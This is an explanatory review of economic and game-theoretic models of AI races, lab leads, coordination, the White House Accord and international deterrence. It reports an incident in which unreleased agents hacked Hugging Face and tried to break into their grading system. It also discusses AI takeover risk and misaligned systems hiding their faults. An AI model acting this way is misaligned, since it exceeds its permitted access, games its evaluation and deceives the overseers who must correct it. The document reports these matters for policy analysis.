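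1. A lab that saves a month adds V to the hazard from its own system. With N labs, each system carries one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the lab counts a cost of only V/N.
2. The lab gains r, because it receives its payoff a month sooner and r is the monthly discount rate. It also gains κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning the prize. Here κ measures how strongly a month's head start improves those odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake.
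3. Setting the cost equal to the gain and multiplying by N gives the racing hurdle:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule, all labs move together, so the industry takes the whole hazard into account and no lab improves its odds of winning. The threshold therefore reduces to V = r.

Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The racing hurdle is then 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under the common rule. A racing lab therefore rejects any delay that would save less than 33 times the minimum saving the industry as a whole would require.

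| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. If a single lab drops to the common rule's 0.06%, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction achieved when the same limit binds everyone. Milder restraint by one lab achieves a similar share of the gain, 28% to 30%. How the rivals respond also depends on the size of the prize. In Gan's baseline, they don't respond to a very small cut by one lab, and with a smaller prize they would speed up.

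The most striking of these figures are assumptions. The 75% is a judgement from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. With a starting figure of 25% instead, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, and a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. Gan also assumed, rather than measured, that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, worked out that V would then be 8.3%, and set κ so that labs would choose exactly that. The calculation therefore shows how strong the pull of the prize would have to be to explain such a fast race, but not whether it is that strong.

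Gan's labs also start level, so the model measures how competition affects speed, not how a lab that was already six months ahead would behave. With the model's κ, a lab that arrives a year before two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time instead of a third. A leader with that advantage might feel able to slow down, or might hurry to keep it. Gan lists visible leads among the things that could change the results.

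### Why more competitors mean more risk

In Gan's model, the hurdle rises from 5.0% a month with two labs to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Each added lab gives the others one more rival whose prize they can take, and every lab then takes into account a smaller fraction of the shared hazard. With four or five labs, research uses the maximum of 95% of computing power, takeoff takes under 15 months and the risk reaches 81%.

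Gan contrasts this with a 2026 model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which the industry has a fixed pool of resources. When more firms share the pool, they move more of it from safety to speed. In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own computing power. The difference matters for policy because breaking up one large developer would resemble the fixed-pool model, while the entry of a well-funded newcomer would be closer to Gan's.

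Both models agree with Armstrong's that more competitors mean more risk, but for different reasons. In Armstrong's model, extra teams increase risk by narrowing the gap between the leader and the runner-up. Gan's model has no such gap because its labs are equal. The effect of extra labs on each lab's behaviour is also less certain than their effect on total risk. If Gan assumes that each new lab adds its own hazard, instead of dividing a fixed amount among more labs, individual labs may put less into research as the field grows. Total risk still rises in every case calculated, from one lab to five.

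### When a leader waits for its rival

Real developers can watch each other and change course, unlike the labs in Gan's model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that adjust their speed at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and public preparedness, advances at a steady rate g, below the firms' top speed of 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk disaster, and the risk grows as that firm gets further above it.

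A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at the smaller rate β. What the firms do depends on the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh sum up in a single number, the effective hazard:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because each would gain by racing away from it.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both stable. Each firm does what it expects the other to do.
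- Above (1 − g)α, racing is no longer stable. Even against a rival that never slows, a firm gains by slowing for a while.

In the middle range, whether a leader slows down depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader that is slightly ahead and exactly at the safety threshold. If the follower will also slow down once the two are level, the leader is better off waiting for it. If the follower will keep racing, waiting gives the leader 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit and racing gives 0.3448, so the leader races even though it gains only about 1.5% by doing so.

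In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer lead can make the leader less cautious, because the leader gives up more by waiting when its advantage is bigger. They note that this gives the follower a reason to hurry, since slowing down would make the leader less willing to wait. In Armstrong's model a lead is time that the leader can spend on safety, while in this one it is also a source of profit.

The two models also differ on information. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay L between when a firm builds a model and when its rival can see it. During the delay a firm can race in secret, and by the time its rival notices, the racing firm has a lasting lead of L × (1 − g). If models stay hidden for six months and safety advances at half the top speed, the secret lead equals three months of full-speed work. When the danger is low, the firms can't keep to a safe pace even if the delay is short. In the middle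 range of danger, provided the hazard never climbs too high, they can do so only if L is short enough. When the danger is high enough, they can do so with any delay.

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their level of safety once, so knowing more about a rival can only change how much risk they take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to a rival's moves, so each can slow down as long as it sees that the other has too. Information about capabilities is therefore more useful when developers have an understanding to enforce than when they are only racing. Gan similarly concludes that labs that published all their capability research at once would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated.

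### An experiment with paired competitors

Most of the evidence in this area is mathematical. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han reported how people behaved in a simple race played for money. They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs. Each participant played a technology company competing against another.

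In every round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, but a winner could have a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair.

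Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Both of the main predictions the researchers had registered in advance failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no difference, and a player's general taste for gambling, measured in an earlier task, didn't predict Unsafe choices.

The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the log-odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.296 (p = 0.048). With a one-step lead, a player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so about 43% of the time. This is weak support for the title's strong claim. The effect is barely significant at the usual threshold, and it isn't significant if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. Simpler analyses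 that estimate a single effect of race position across all situations don't detect it. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction.

The rival's last move was a much better predictor. In the same analysis, the odds of an Unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had played Unsafe (log-odds coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). Fernández Domingos and Han warn that this is an association, since each choice also depends on everything that came before it. The result still fits Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where firms race because they expect their rivals to.

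The experiment provides little evidence about shared catastrophe. Under its rules, a setback could hurt only the winner, however recklessly the losing players had behaved. It tested whether people will gamble with their own earnings to get ahead. A developer deciding whether to gamble with everyone's safety might be more careful, or less careful if others would bear most of the harm.

### What the results assume

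All of these models assume a trade-off between safety and speed, and Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's assume that the rate of trade-off is constant. Some safety work probably makes a system more useful to customers, which would give even a developer with no lead a reason to do it. The models apply to precautions that slow a developer down without this commercial benefit.

Armstrong's result also assumes that the loser does no harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption so that both states' safety levels matter. The race then becomes more dangerous, because each state bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. This seems more realistic for AI, since a developer that is a few months behind will usually finish its system anyway.

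Some rivals may also fear a disaster more than others. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, by analogy with their greater care to avoid casualties in war. If that is right, a democracy chooses less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it has to keep up with a less careful rival. The mathematics is the same for a race against any state or company that cares less about the danger.

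A leader can easily misjudge its lead, because developers keep models unreleased for months. Suppose that, for the bitter rivals from the first example, complete safety would delay a developer by ten months, and the leader believes it is six months ahead when it is really one month ahead. It chooses a safety level of 0.6. A runner-up that knows the truth wins with a level just under 0.5. The chance of disaster is then about 50%, compared with 90% if the leader had known how close the race was. The mistake makes disaster less likely, but the leader loses the race, so a leader that isn't sure of its lead has good reason to act as if the lead were short.

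The models also take the lead and the enmity as given, but a government may lengthen the lead in a way that increases the enmity. In Armstrong's formula, the leader's safety level depends only on the ratio of lead to enmity (Δ/e). If chip controls doubled a lead from two months to four and also doubled the rival's enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.4.

In Armstrong's model, the leader uses its whole lead for safety because it has no other use for it. It gets no reward for winning by a wide margin, has no investors or customers waiting for the next release, and agrees with everyone else about how bad a disaster would be. The formula therefore gives the most safety that competition allows, and a real leader may choose less.

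## Whether a leader would spend its lead on safety

How much safety a real developer would get out of its lead depends on what it wants, when it slows down and what its rivals do in the meantime.

### The safety-margin argument

Aschenbrenner argued for using a lead as a safety margin. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and then go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months. He thought a careful developer might need to delay by six months or so during that period to be sure it could still control its systems. A developer with a two-year lead could do that and still be eighteen months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, so it would probably continue without delaying.

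Aschenbrenner thought a lead was perhaps the only way to get time for safety work. He called a safety treaty with China fanciful because either side could easily break out of it and would be tempted to.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants more time than that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment. But the whole American lead over China is only four to eight months on most public tests. Amodei therefore wants companies in democratic countries to slow down together, rather than Anthropic using up its own lead. He also wants democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

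### When a month is worth most

Amodei thinks the pause that some people proposed in 2023 made little sense. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models.

A second reason to delay a pause is that the company's AI systems will be more capable later and can do more safety research each month. Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote a supplement to *AI 2040*, a 2026 policy scenario, on how a careful company should use its lead. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, they expect AI systems to do much of the safety research. By default, they would have the company pause once its systems are capable enough to take over AI research and safety research from people, provided the company can make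 them trustworthy.

When Gan models an 18-month takeoff, capability reaches its halfway point only after about 15 months, and Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three. In the model, knowledge gained early still protects later systems, so a month of safety work isn't worth most at the end. Each month of safety research at the baseline rate cuts all the danger still ahead by about 8%, whenever it happens. If a pause didn't also give developers time to accumulate chips, an early pause would be slightly better than a late one, because it would protect against more of the danger and the developer would be waiting with a weaker system.

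Late months are worth more only if researchers learn faster from stronger models. Gan's calibration holds the rate of learning constant, while Amodei, Greenblatt and Larsen think it rises. Their view seems more plausible for research on deception or escape, which are hard to study in models incapable of either. It is less obvious for work such as securing data centres, which a developer can do at any time.

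Waiting is also risky, because a developer that wants to stop just short of danger has to know where the danger starts. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some risk of losing control as AI becomes more capable in exchange for more time at the highest capability level.

An early pause could make the most dangerous stretch of AI development go by even faster if the pause didn't last. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, warned in the 2026 interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the world would keep building chips during a slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed, developers would resume with perhaps ten or even a hundred times as much computing power.

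### Where the lead came from

Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI governance researcher, objects that the length of a lead is a poor guide to whether the leader will do the necessary safety work, because the effect depends on where the lead came from. For example, suppose that a leader could build a dangerous system in January 2030 and its rival could build one in March.

| | Leader could build it | Rival builds it | Lead |
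|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | January 2030 | March 2030 | 2 months |
| Rival slows by four months | January 2030 | July 2030 | 6 months |
| Leader speeds up by four months | September 2029 | March 2030 | 6 months |

The lead grows to six months whether the rival slows down or the leader speeds up. If the rival slows down, a patient leader can hold back until July, so the world gets four more months of safety work. If the leader speeds up, the rival still arrives in March, and the world gets no extra time. But the leader can study nearly dangerous systems for six months instead of two, which is useful if later months of safety work are worth more.

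Even that benefit can disappear if the leader's progress speeds up its rival. Rivals can copy what worked, and investors may put more money into helping them catch up. If the rival in the last row arrived in January instead of March, the leader would still have a four-month lead, twice what it started with, but the world would have two months less time than at the start. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can pull others more strongly towards better safety practices, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

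A leader can also lose less of its lead by slowing down if its followers depend on it. If Chinese developers get much of their progress from American models and leaked methods, they will slow down when the Americans do, and a three-month pause will shorten the American lead by less than three months. Greenblatt and Larsen think that slowing early could use up almost none of the lead in that case. But a follower can keep learning from the leader's existing models during the pause.

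### What planners would do with the months

In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings. The leading American company finds signs that its newest system is misaligned, while its Chinese rival is about two months behind. In the race ending, the company carries on, loses control and humanity dies out. In the slowdown ending, it stops using the suspect system and builds safer ones. Humanity survives, but a small group ends up with enormous power. The outcomes are invented, so the scenario isn't evidence that two months would be enough. It does illustrate how spending a lead on safety could prevent a catastrophic loss of control but still leave power dangerously concentrated.

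The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which followed in July 2026, recommends a plan rather than making a forecast. Greenblatt is one of its six authors. Under the plan, called Plan A, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Another author, Eli Lifland, compared Plan A with the alternatives, and Hamamoto (2026) reports Lifland's estimates in *What Is AI 2040?* The period in the table runs from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over the world.

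| Plan | Who slows down | Length of the period | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Authors' odds of the plan happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China, under a verified deal | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The United States, after sabotaging China's programme | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | American developers, under domestic regulation | About 18 months | 45% | 8–25% |
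| C | The leading developer, by its own choice | About 13 months | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Almost nobody | About 12 months | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. Moving from Plan D to Plan C adds only about a month but raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 15 percentage points, while the next five years add 32. The extra month probably explains only part of the 15-point gain, because a company willing to stop at all is likely to be more careful in other ways and to put more of its resources into safety.

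Plan C is the plainest version of the safety-margin argument. Greenblatt and Larsen assume a lead of one to twelve months and managers who will accept a delay of several months. The company uses most of its lead on the pause but keeps some for afterwards, so that the AI systems that take over its research don't have to rush either. Even so, Greenblatt and Larsen say that an AI takeover is arguably the most likely result. Hamamoto reports widely different estimates from the *AI 2040* team. Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover under Plan C at about 20%, while Larsen and Kokotajlo put it at about 70%.

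Kokotajlo is pessimistic mainly because a misaligned system could hide its faults until it no longer needed to, so developers can't just test, fix and move on. He also expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes to restart training with a different design. If he is right, a lead of a few months might be long enough for one of those stops.

A developer with too short a lead could still stop and let others overtake it. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* lists this as one possible outcome for an imaginary responsible developer, along with a coordinated pause of more than four months. The developer could then put everything into safety research and give the results to whoever was in front. Greenblatt and Larsen think this might look obviously right in hindsight, but they doubt any chief executive would agree to it.

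### What leading developers have held back

Leading developers have sometimes delayed a release when they were far enough ahead to do so. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after spending part of the interval on safety work. GPT-4 then led Epoch AI's index for almost a year. Because Claude Mythos Preview was so much better at hacking than its predecessors, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in April 2026, so that they could secure their software. In June the company launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

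These cases fit the safety-margin argument, but neither shows a developer slowing its capability work. A company can withhold a model from the public and still use it to build the next one. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also competes at the frontier, made this distinction when he endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. He said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

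Withholding a model mainly prevents misuse by outsiders. It does less to prevent loss of control, which can begin inside the company. In an incident that helped change Amodei's mind, a swarm of unreleased agents that OpenAI was testing hacked another company, Hugging Face, and tried to break into the system that graded their work.

Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. If so, it has passed Karnofsky's proposed test of being willing to hurt its own chances, though this is the company's own account. Two months after Amodei called for slower progress, Anthropic released a new model and took first place on the Artificial Analysis index. Outsiders can't tell from the release date whether Anthropic ignored his advice, since it might have moved even faster without it.

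### Competition, and the law against agreements

Some executives say openly that competition makes it hard to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman told employees that the company was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors would not want to coordinate, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*. Days later he publicly backed Amodei's proposal for a global slowdown, as did Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

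Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that racing for customers and investors is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but objects to letting Amodei set the pace. His company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slowed down, the leader would lose less than if it stopped alone, and it might also keep its lead. That is a reason to have someone else set and enforce the limit, but it is a weak argument against having one, because a follower that proposed a limit would also benefit, by gaining time to catch up.

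American antitrust law makes joint restraint harder. A company may slow down on its own, but an agreement among competitors to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. On 18 September 2026, six days after his essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX). They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one.

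Whatever the courts decide about the suit, the legal risk arises when labs agree to slow down together. In Gan's model, that does far more good than one lab slowing down alone. A limit set by Congress would bind every American developer without requiring them to agree with each other.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

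- Technical controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these and oversees the repairs.

The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also leaves the choice of auditor open and doesn't specify a single testing method. But the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

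The Accord doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan argues that the Accord therefore won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. The audits could lower the risk if they made companies do more safety work, but Gan's figures suggest this would still leave the risk high. If every racing lab raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. With a common limit on capability research, it would be about 4%.

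Amodei's November essay proposes legislation that would go further than the Accord. It would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators with employee-like access, and set speed limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, but that only a law could make its competitors do the same.

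## How a large lead becomes power over other states, and how they respond

Governments are reluctant to slow AI down partly because they fear what a rival with a large lead could do to them. Their worst case is that the rival gains a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the term, defined it as an advantage large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". A lead of a few months in today's models falls far short of that. The argument that a lead could grow that large has four steps, each with its own requirements.

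| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research | Systems that can do the whole job, and enough chips to run many copies |
| The gap in capability widens | Faster progress, and a rival that can't get hold of the leader's models or methods |
| Capability becomes economic and military strength | Factories, energy, testing and trained forces |
| The leader overrules its rivals | A way around nuclear weapons, and the will to act before others catch up or attack |

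### How automated research widens a gap

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times as fast, they note, a decade of AI development would take one year.

Suppose, for example, that the leader automates its research six months before its rival, and that automation makes each side's progress ten times as fast for a year before it returns to its old speed. By the time the rival automates, the leader has made five years' worth of ordinary progress and is that far ahead. The gap stays the same for the next six months, while both sides move at the faster speed. Then the leader slows down while the rival is still moving fast, and a year after the rival automated, the gap is back to six months of ordinary progress.

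The rival always reaches each level six months after the leader did, but the leader gets much more done in those six months. On these assumptions, the leader's large advantage is temporary, and it has to turn that advantage into something lasting within about a year. It could also try to keep the rival from automating at all, by denying it chips or sabotaging its work.

### The Gulf War comparison

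Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and its dug-in troops were about as numerous as the American-led coalition's. Attackers normally need three to five times as many soldiers as dug-in defenders. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition had unspectacular advantages such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

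Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology would normally be, because AI might squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual speed, a lead of two to three years would equal 20 to 30 years of normal progress. But Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, which would equal only about six years. For seven months to equal 20 years, military technology would have to advance about 34 times as fast as usual. Aschenbrenner does allow that a lead of months might be enough if AI went from human level to far beyond it within months, for example because the leader could shut down an opponent's forces by hacking them.

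The comparison has other weaknesses. In 1991 the coalition's better weapons were already built and its crews trained, while a developer a few months ahead in AI would at first have only better designs. The coalition also bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war began. Even after its one-sided victory, the coalition did not control Iraq, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power until the 2003 invasion.

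Above all, Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "subnuclear dominance" for a state's ability to subdue its adversaries in most conflicts while still having to respect their nuclear forces. A cyberweapon that destroyed a country's critical infrastructure might bring this kind of dominance. They call it a "strategic monopoly" when nuclear forces no longer protect the adversaries. That would require something like sensors that could find every submarine and mobile launcher, or a missile defence that stopped almost every missile.

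Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to provide such things, along with millions of mouse-sized drones that could find and disable an enemy's warheads. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, doubts that an early superintelligence could do this. States can keep their nuclear command systems off any network, and an attack that missed a small part of the arsenal could leave dozens of warheads available for retaliation. The attacker would have to succeed almost completely on the first attempt, against an opponent who had been watching its progress for months. Subnuclear dominance therefore seems much easier to reach, but it would still leave smaller countries that lack nuclear weapons at the leader's mercy.

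### Can a follower keep up?

The second step, in which the gap widens, assumes that followers can't use what the leader builds. Suppose a leader's model designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and the leader then sells access to the third. A fast follower could use that third model to help build a fourth, without having paid to develop the first three, and might take the lead.

The leader can prevent this by keeping its best models internal and releasing weaker or narrower ones. But it then gives up revenue it may need for chips, and competitors at home may sell what it holds back. Secrecy also fails if someone steals the model. Aschenbrenner warns that unless American laboratories improve their security, China could copy an automated researcher and start its own run of rapid progress, perhaps with fewer precautions. But Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power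 could keep it behind even with the same models.

Leaks may also become rarer as AI takes over the research. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that once AI systems do all the important research, no human employee will know enough to sell secrets or take them to a new job, and foreign governments will have nobody to recruit. That is plausible for spying, but it depends on the AI systems being loyal and on the leader keeping hackers out.

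In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that competition over AI is not a race. Military AI has no endpoint like landing on the Moon, and knowledge about it leaks so easily that when one competitor speeds up, others can speed up too. OpenAI said little about how it had built o1, its first reasoning model, when it released the model in September 2024. But the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched o1 with R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that a state could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation.

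They have a good case against careless talk of "winning", but people who believe in a decisive advantage already assume that the leader might do one of those things. Their examples of leads that lasted also complicate the argument. In stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to make the most advanced chips, leaders have stayed ahead for decades because the advantage lies in factories and practical know-how. A country that used a brief lead in software to build better factories and weapons would be moving into a field where knowledge spreads more slowly.

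Arbel and Tokson also doubt that automated research will keep speeding up. Each further gain in AI performance has required a much larger increase in computing power, so they expect hardware, industry and electricity to limit progress. China may be stronger than the United States on some of these. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that China had built about as much electricity generating capacity in a decade as the United States' entire capacity.

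### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country might dominate without weapons if it came to produce nearly everything. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative analysis by Tom Davidson, asks whether the leader in AI could reach that position.

In ordinary exponential growth, two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson argues that AI could change this by letting a country turn output into more labour, in the form of AI systems and robots, which then produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. In the simplest version, output after t years is

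Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting size and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times the economy's current size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Take two economies of sizes 2 and 1, growing at first by 4% and 2% a year. After 20 years the larger is six times the size of the smaller, and after 24 years it is 26 times the size. The formula would make it infinitely large in year 25, so it can describe growth only until resources or the limits of technology get in the way. Most economists don't expect AI to speed growth up greatly in the first place, as Davidson acknowledges.

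Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow as one bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if every country got the technology at once, the rest of the world could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks an early lead in AI might take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would bring the US share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

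The leader would also have to do without foreign suppliers, such as the Dutch company ASML, whose machines every maker of advanced chips needs. Davidson supposes that cutting off trade might temporarily reduce everyone's output to a third, but if economies were doubling every year or faster, the leader would soon recover.

Davidson finds the spread of technology a harder problem. The United States would earn the most from its AI by selling AI services to countries that have the factories and workers. American AI systems would tell German workers how to build robots with German machines, and Germany could then use those robots to build more. To stop this, the US government would have to ban profitable sales and shut out friendly democracies, against the wishes of American companies. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and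 well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks this effort would most likely come from an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls against authoritarian countries. A Chinese-led bloc could do the same if China were ahead, and so could a small group that had seized power inside the leading country.

Any such effort would also take time. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. Davidson calculated that a company starting with $1 trillion would overtake everyone else in nine months if its capital doubled every month. He estimated that physical capital would at first double about once a year, so the company would need almost nine years. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible if AI research had already advanced rapidly. Even so, a few months' head start is very little unless factories can produce more factories far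 faster than they do now.

A temporary economic lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar system's energy would be hard to catch up with. It isn't clear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of those resources, especially if other countries anticipated the attempt.

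### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Countries that are behind may try to stop the leader before it gains power over them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state can't safely let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could either lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate every other state. They therefore expect a threatened state to disable the project before it succeeds, and they expect the leader, knowing this, not to try for a monopoly. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

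The attacker could escalate in steps, first spying on developers' messages and devices, then secretly sabotaging training runs, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It could then launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, strike them with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Defence would be difficult because missiles can destroy any data centre above ground, and one deep underground would take three to five times as long to build.

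Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already in this position but have to maintain it. They recommend making each step of escalation clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war, and putting large data centres far from cities. Inspections would let a rival tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They also advise against fortifying data centres, just as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable.

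Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. He treats the United States as the leader, though the logic is the same if China is ahead.

| Claim | Probability | Main reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% | Its nuclear forces might survive, and many influential Chinese doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence |
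| China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months | About 60% | It may fear escalation, or expect to catch up anyway |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | It may think China is bluffing, or carry on in hardened or scattered data centres |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, slows AI substantially. The result is sensitive to the guesses, and would be 51% if each claim had a probability of 80%.

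Critics say that deterrence needs a clear line that a rival must not cross, and that AI development doesn't have one. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but a developer can add chips and automate research a little at a time without giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Delaney replies that vague threats can deter too. Russia doesn't know which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, and is probably more careful as a result. An attacker can also start with small acts of sabotage, which show what it won't tolerate while there is still time to negotiate. This works only if the other side interprets the signals correctly, and training runs fail without sabotage often enough to cause confusion.

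The doctrine also conflicts with the safety-margin argument. Aschenbrenner wants American laboratories locked down so that China can't steal their work. Hendrycks and colleagues think that security good enough to stop a superpower is implausible and that attempting it would alarm China. A rival that can't see into a project or reach it with a cyberattack has fewer options short of missiles. A country that expects to catch up within months also has little reason to risk a war. Measures that lengthen a lead by cutting off rivals may therefore make sabotage more tempting.

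### When rivals can make a deal

If a follower is close enough to be a threat, the leader might instead pay it to stop. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models such a bargain between two states. In each period, each state decides whether to do AI research, which is costly and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both. Ordinary discoveries bring some benefit, but at an unknown point a discovery produces transformative AI. The winner then gains in every later period, and the loser is worse off.

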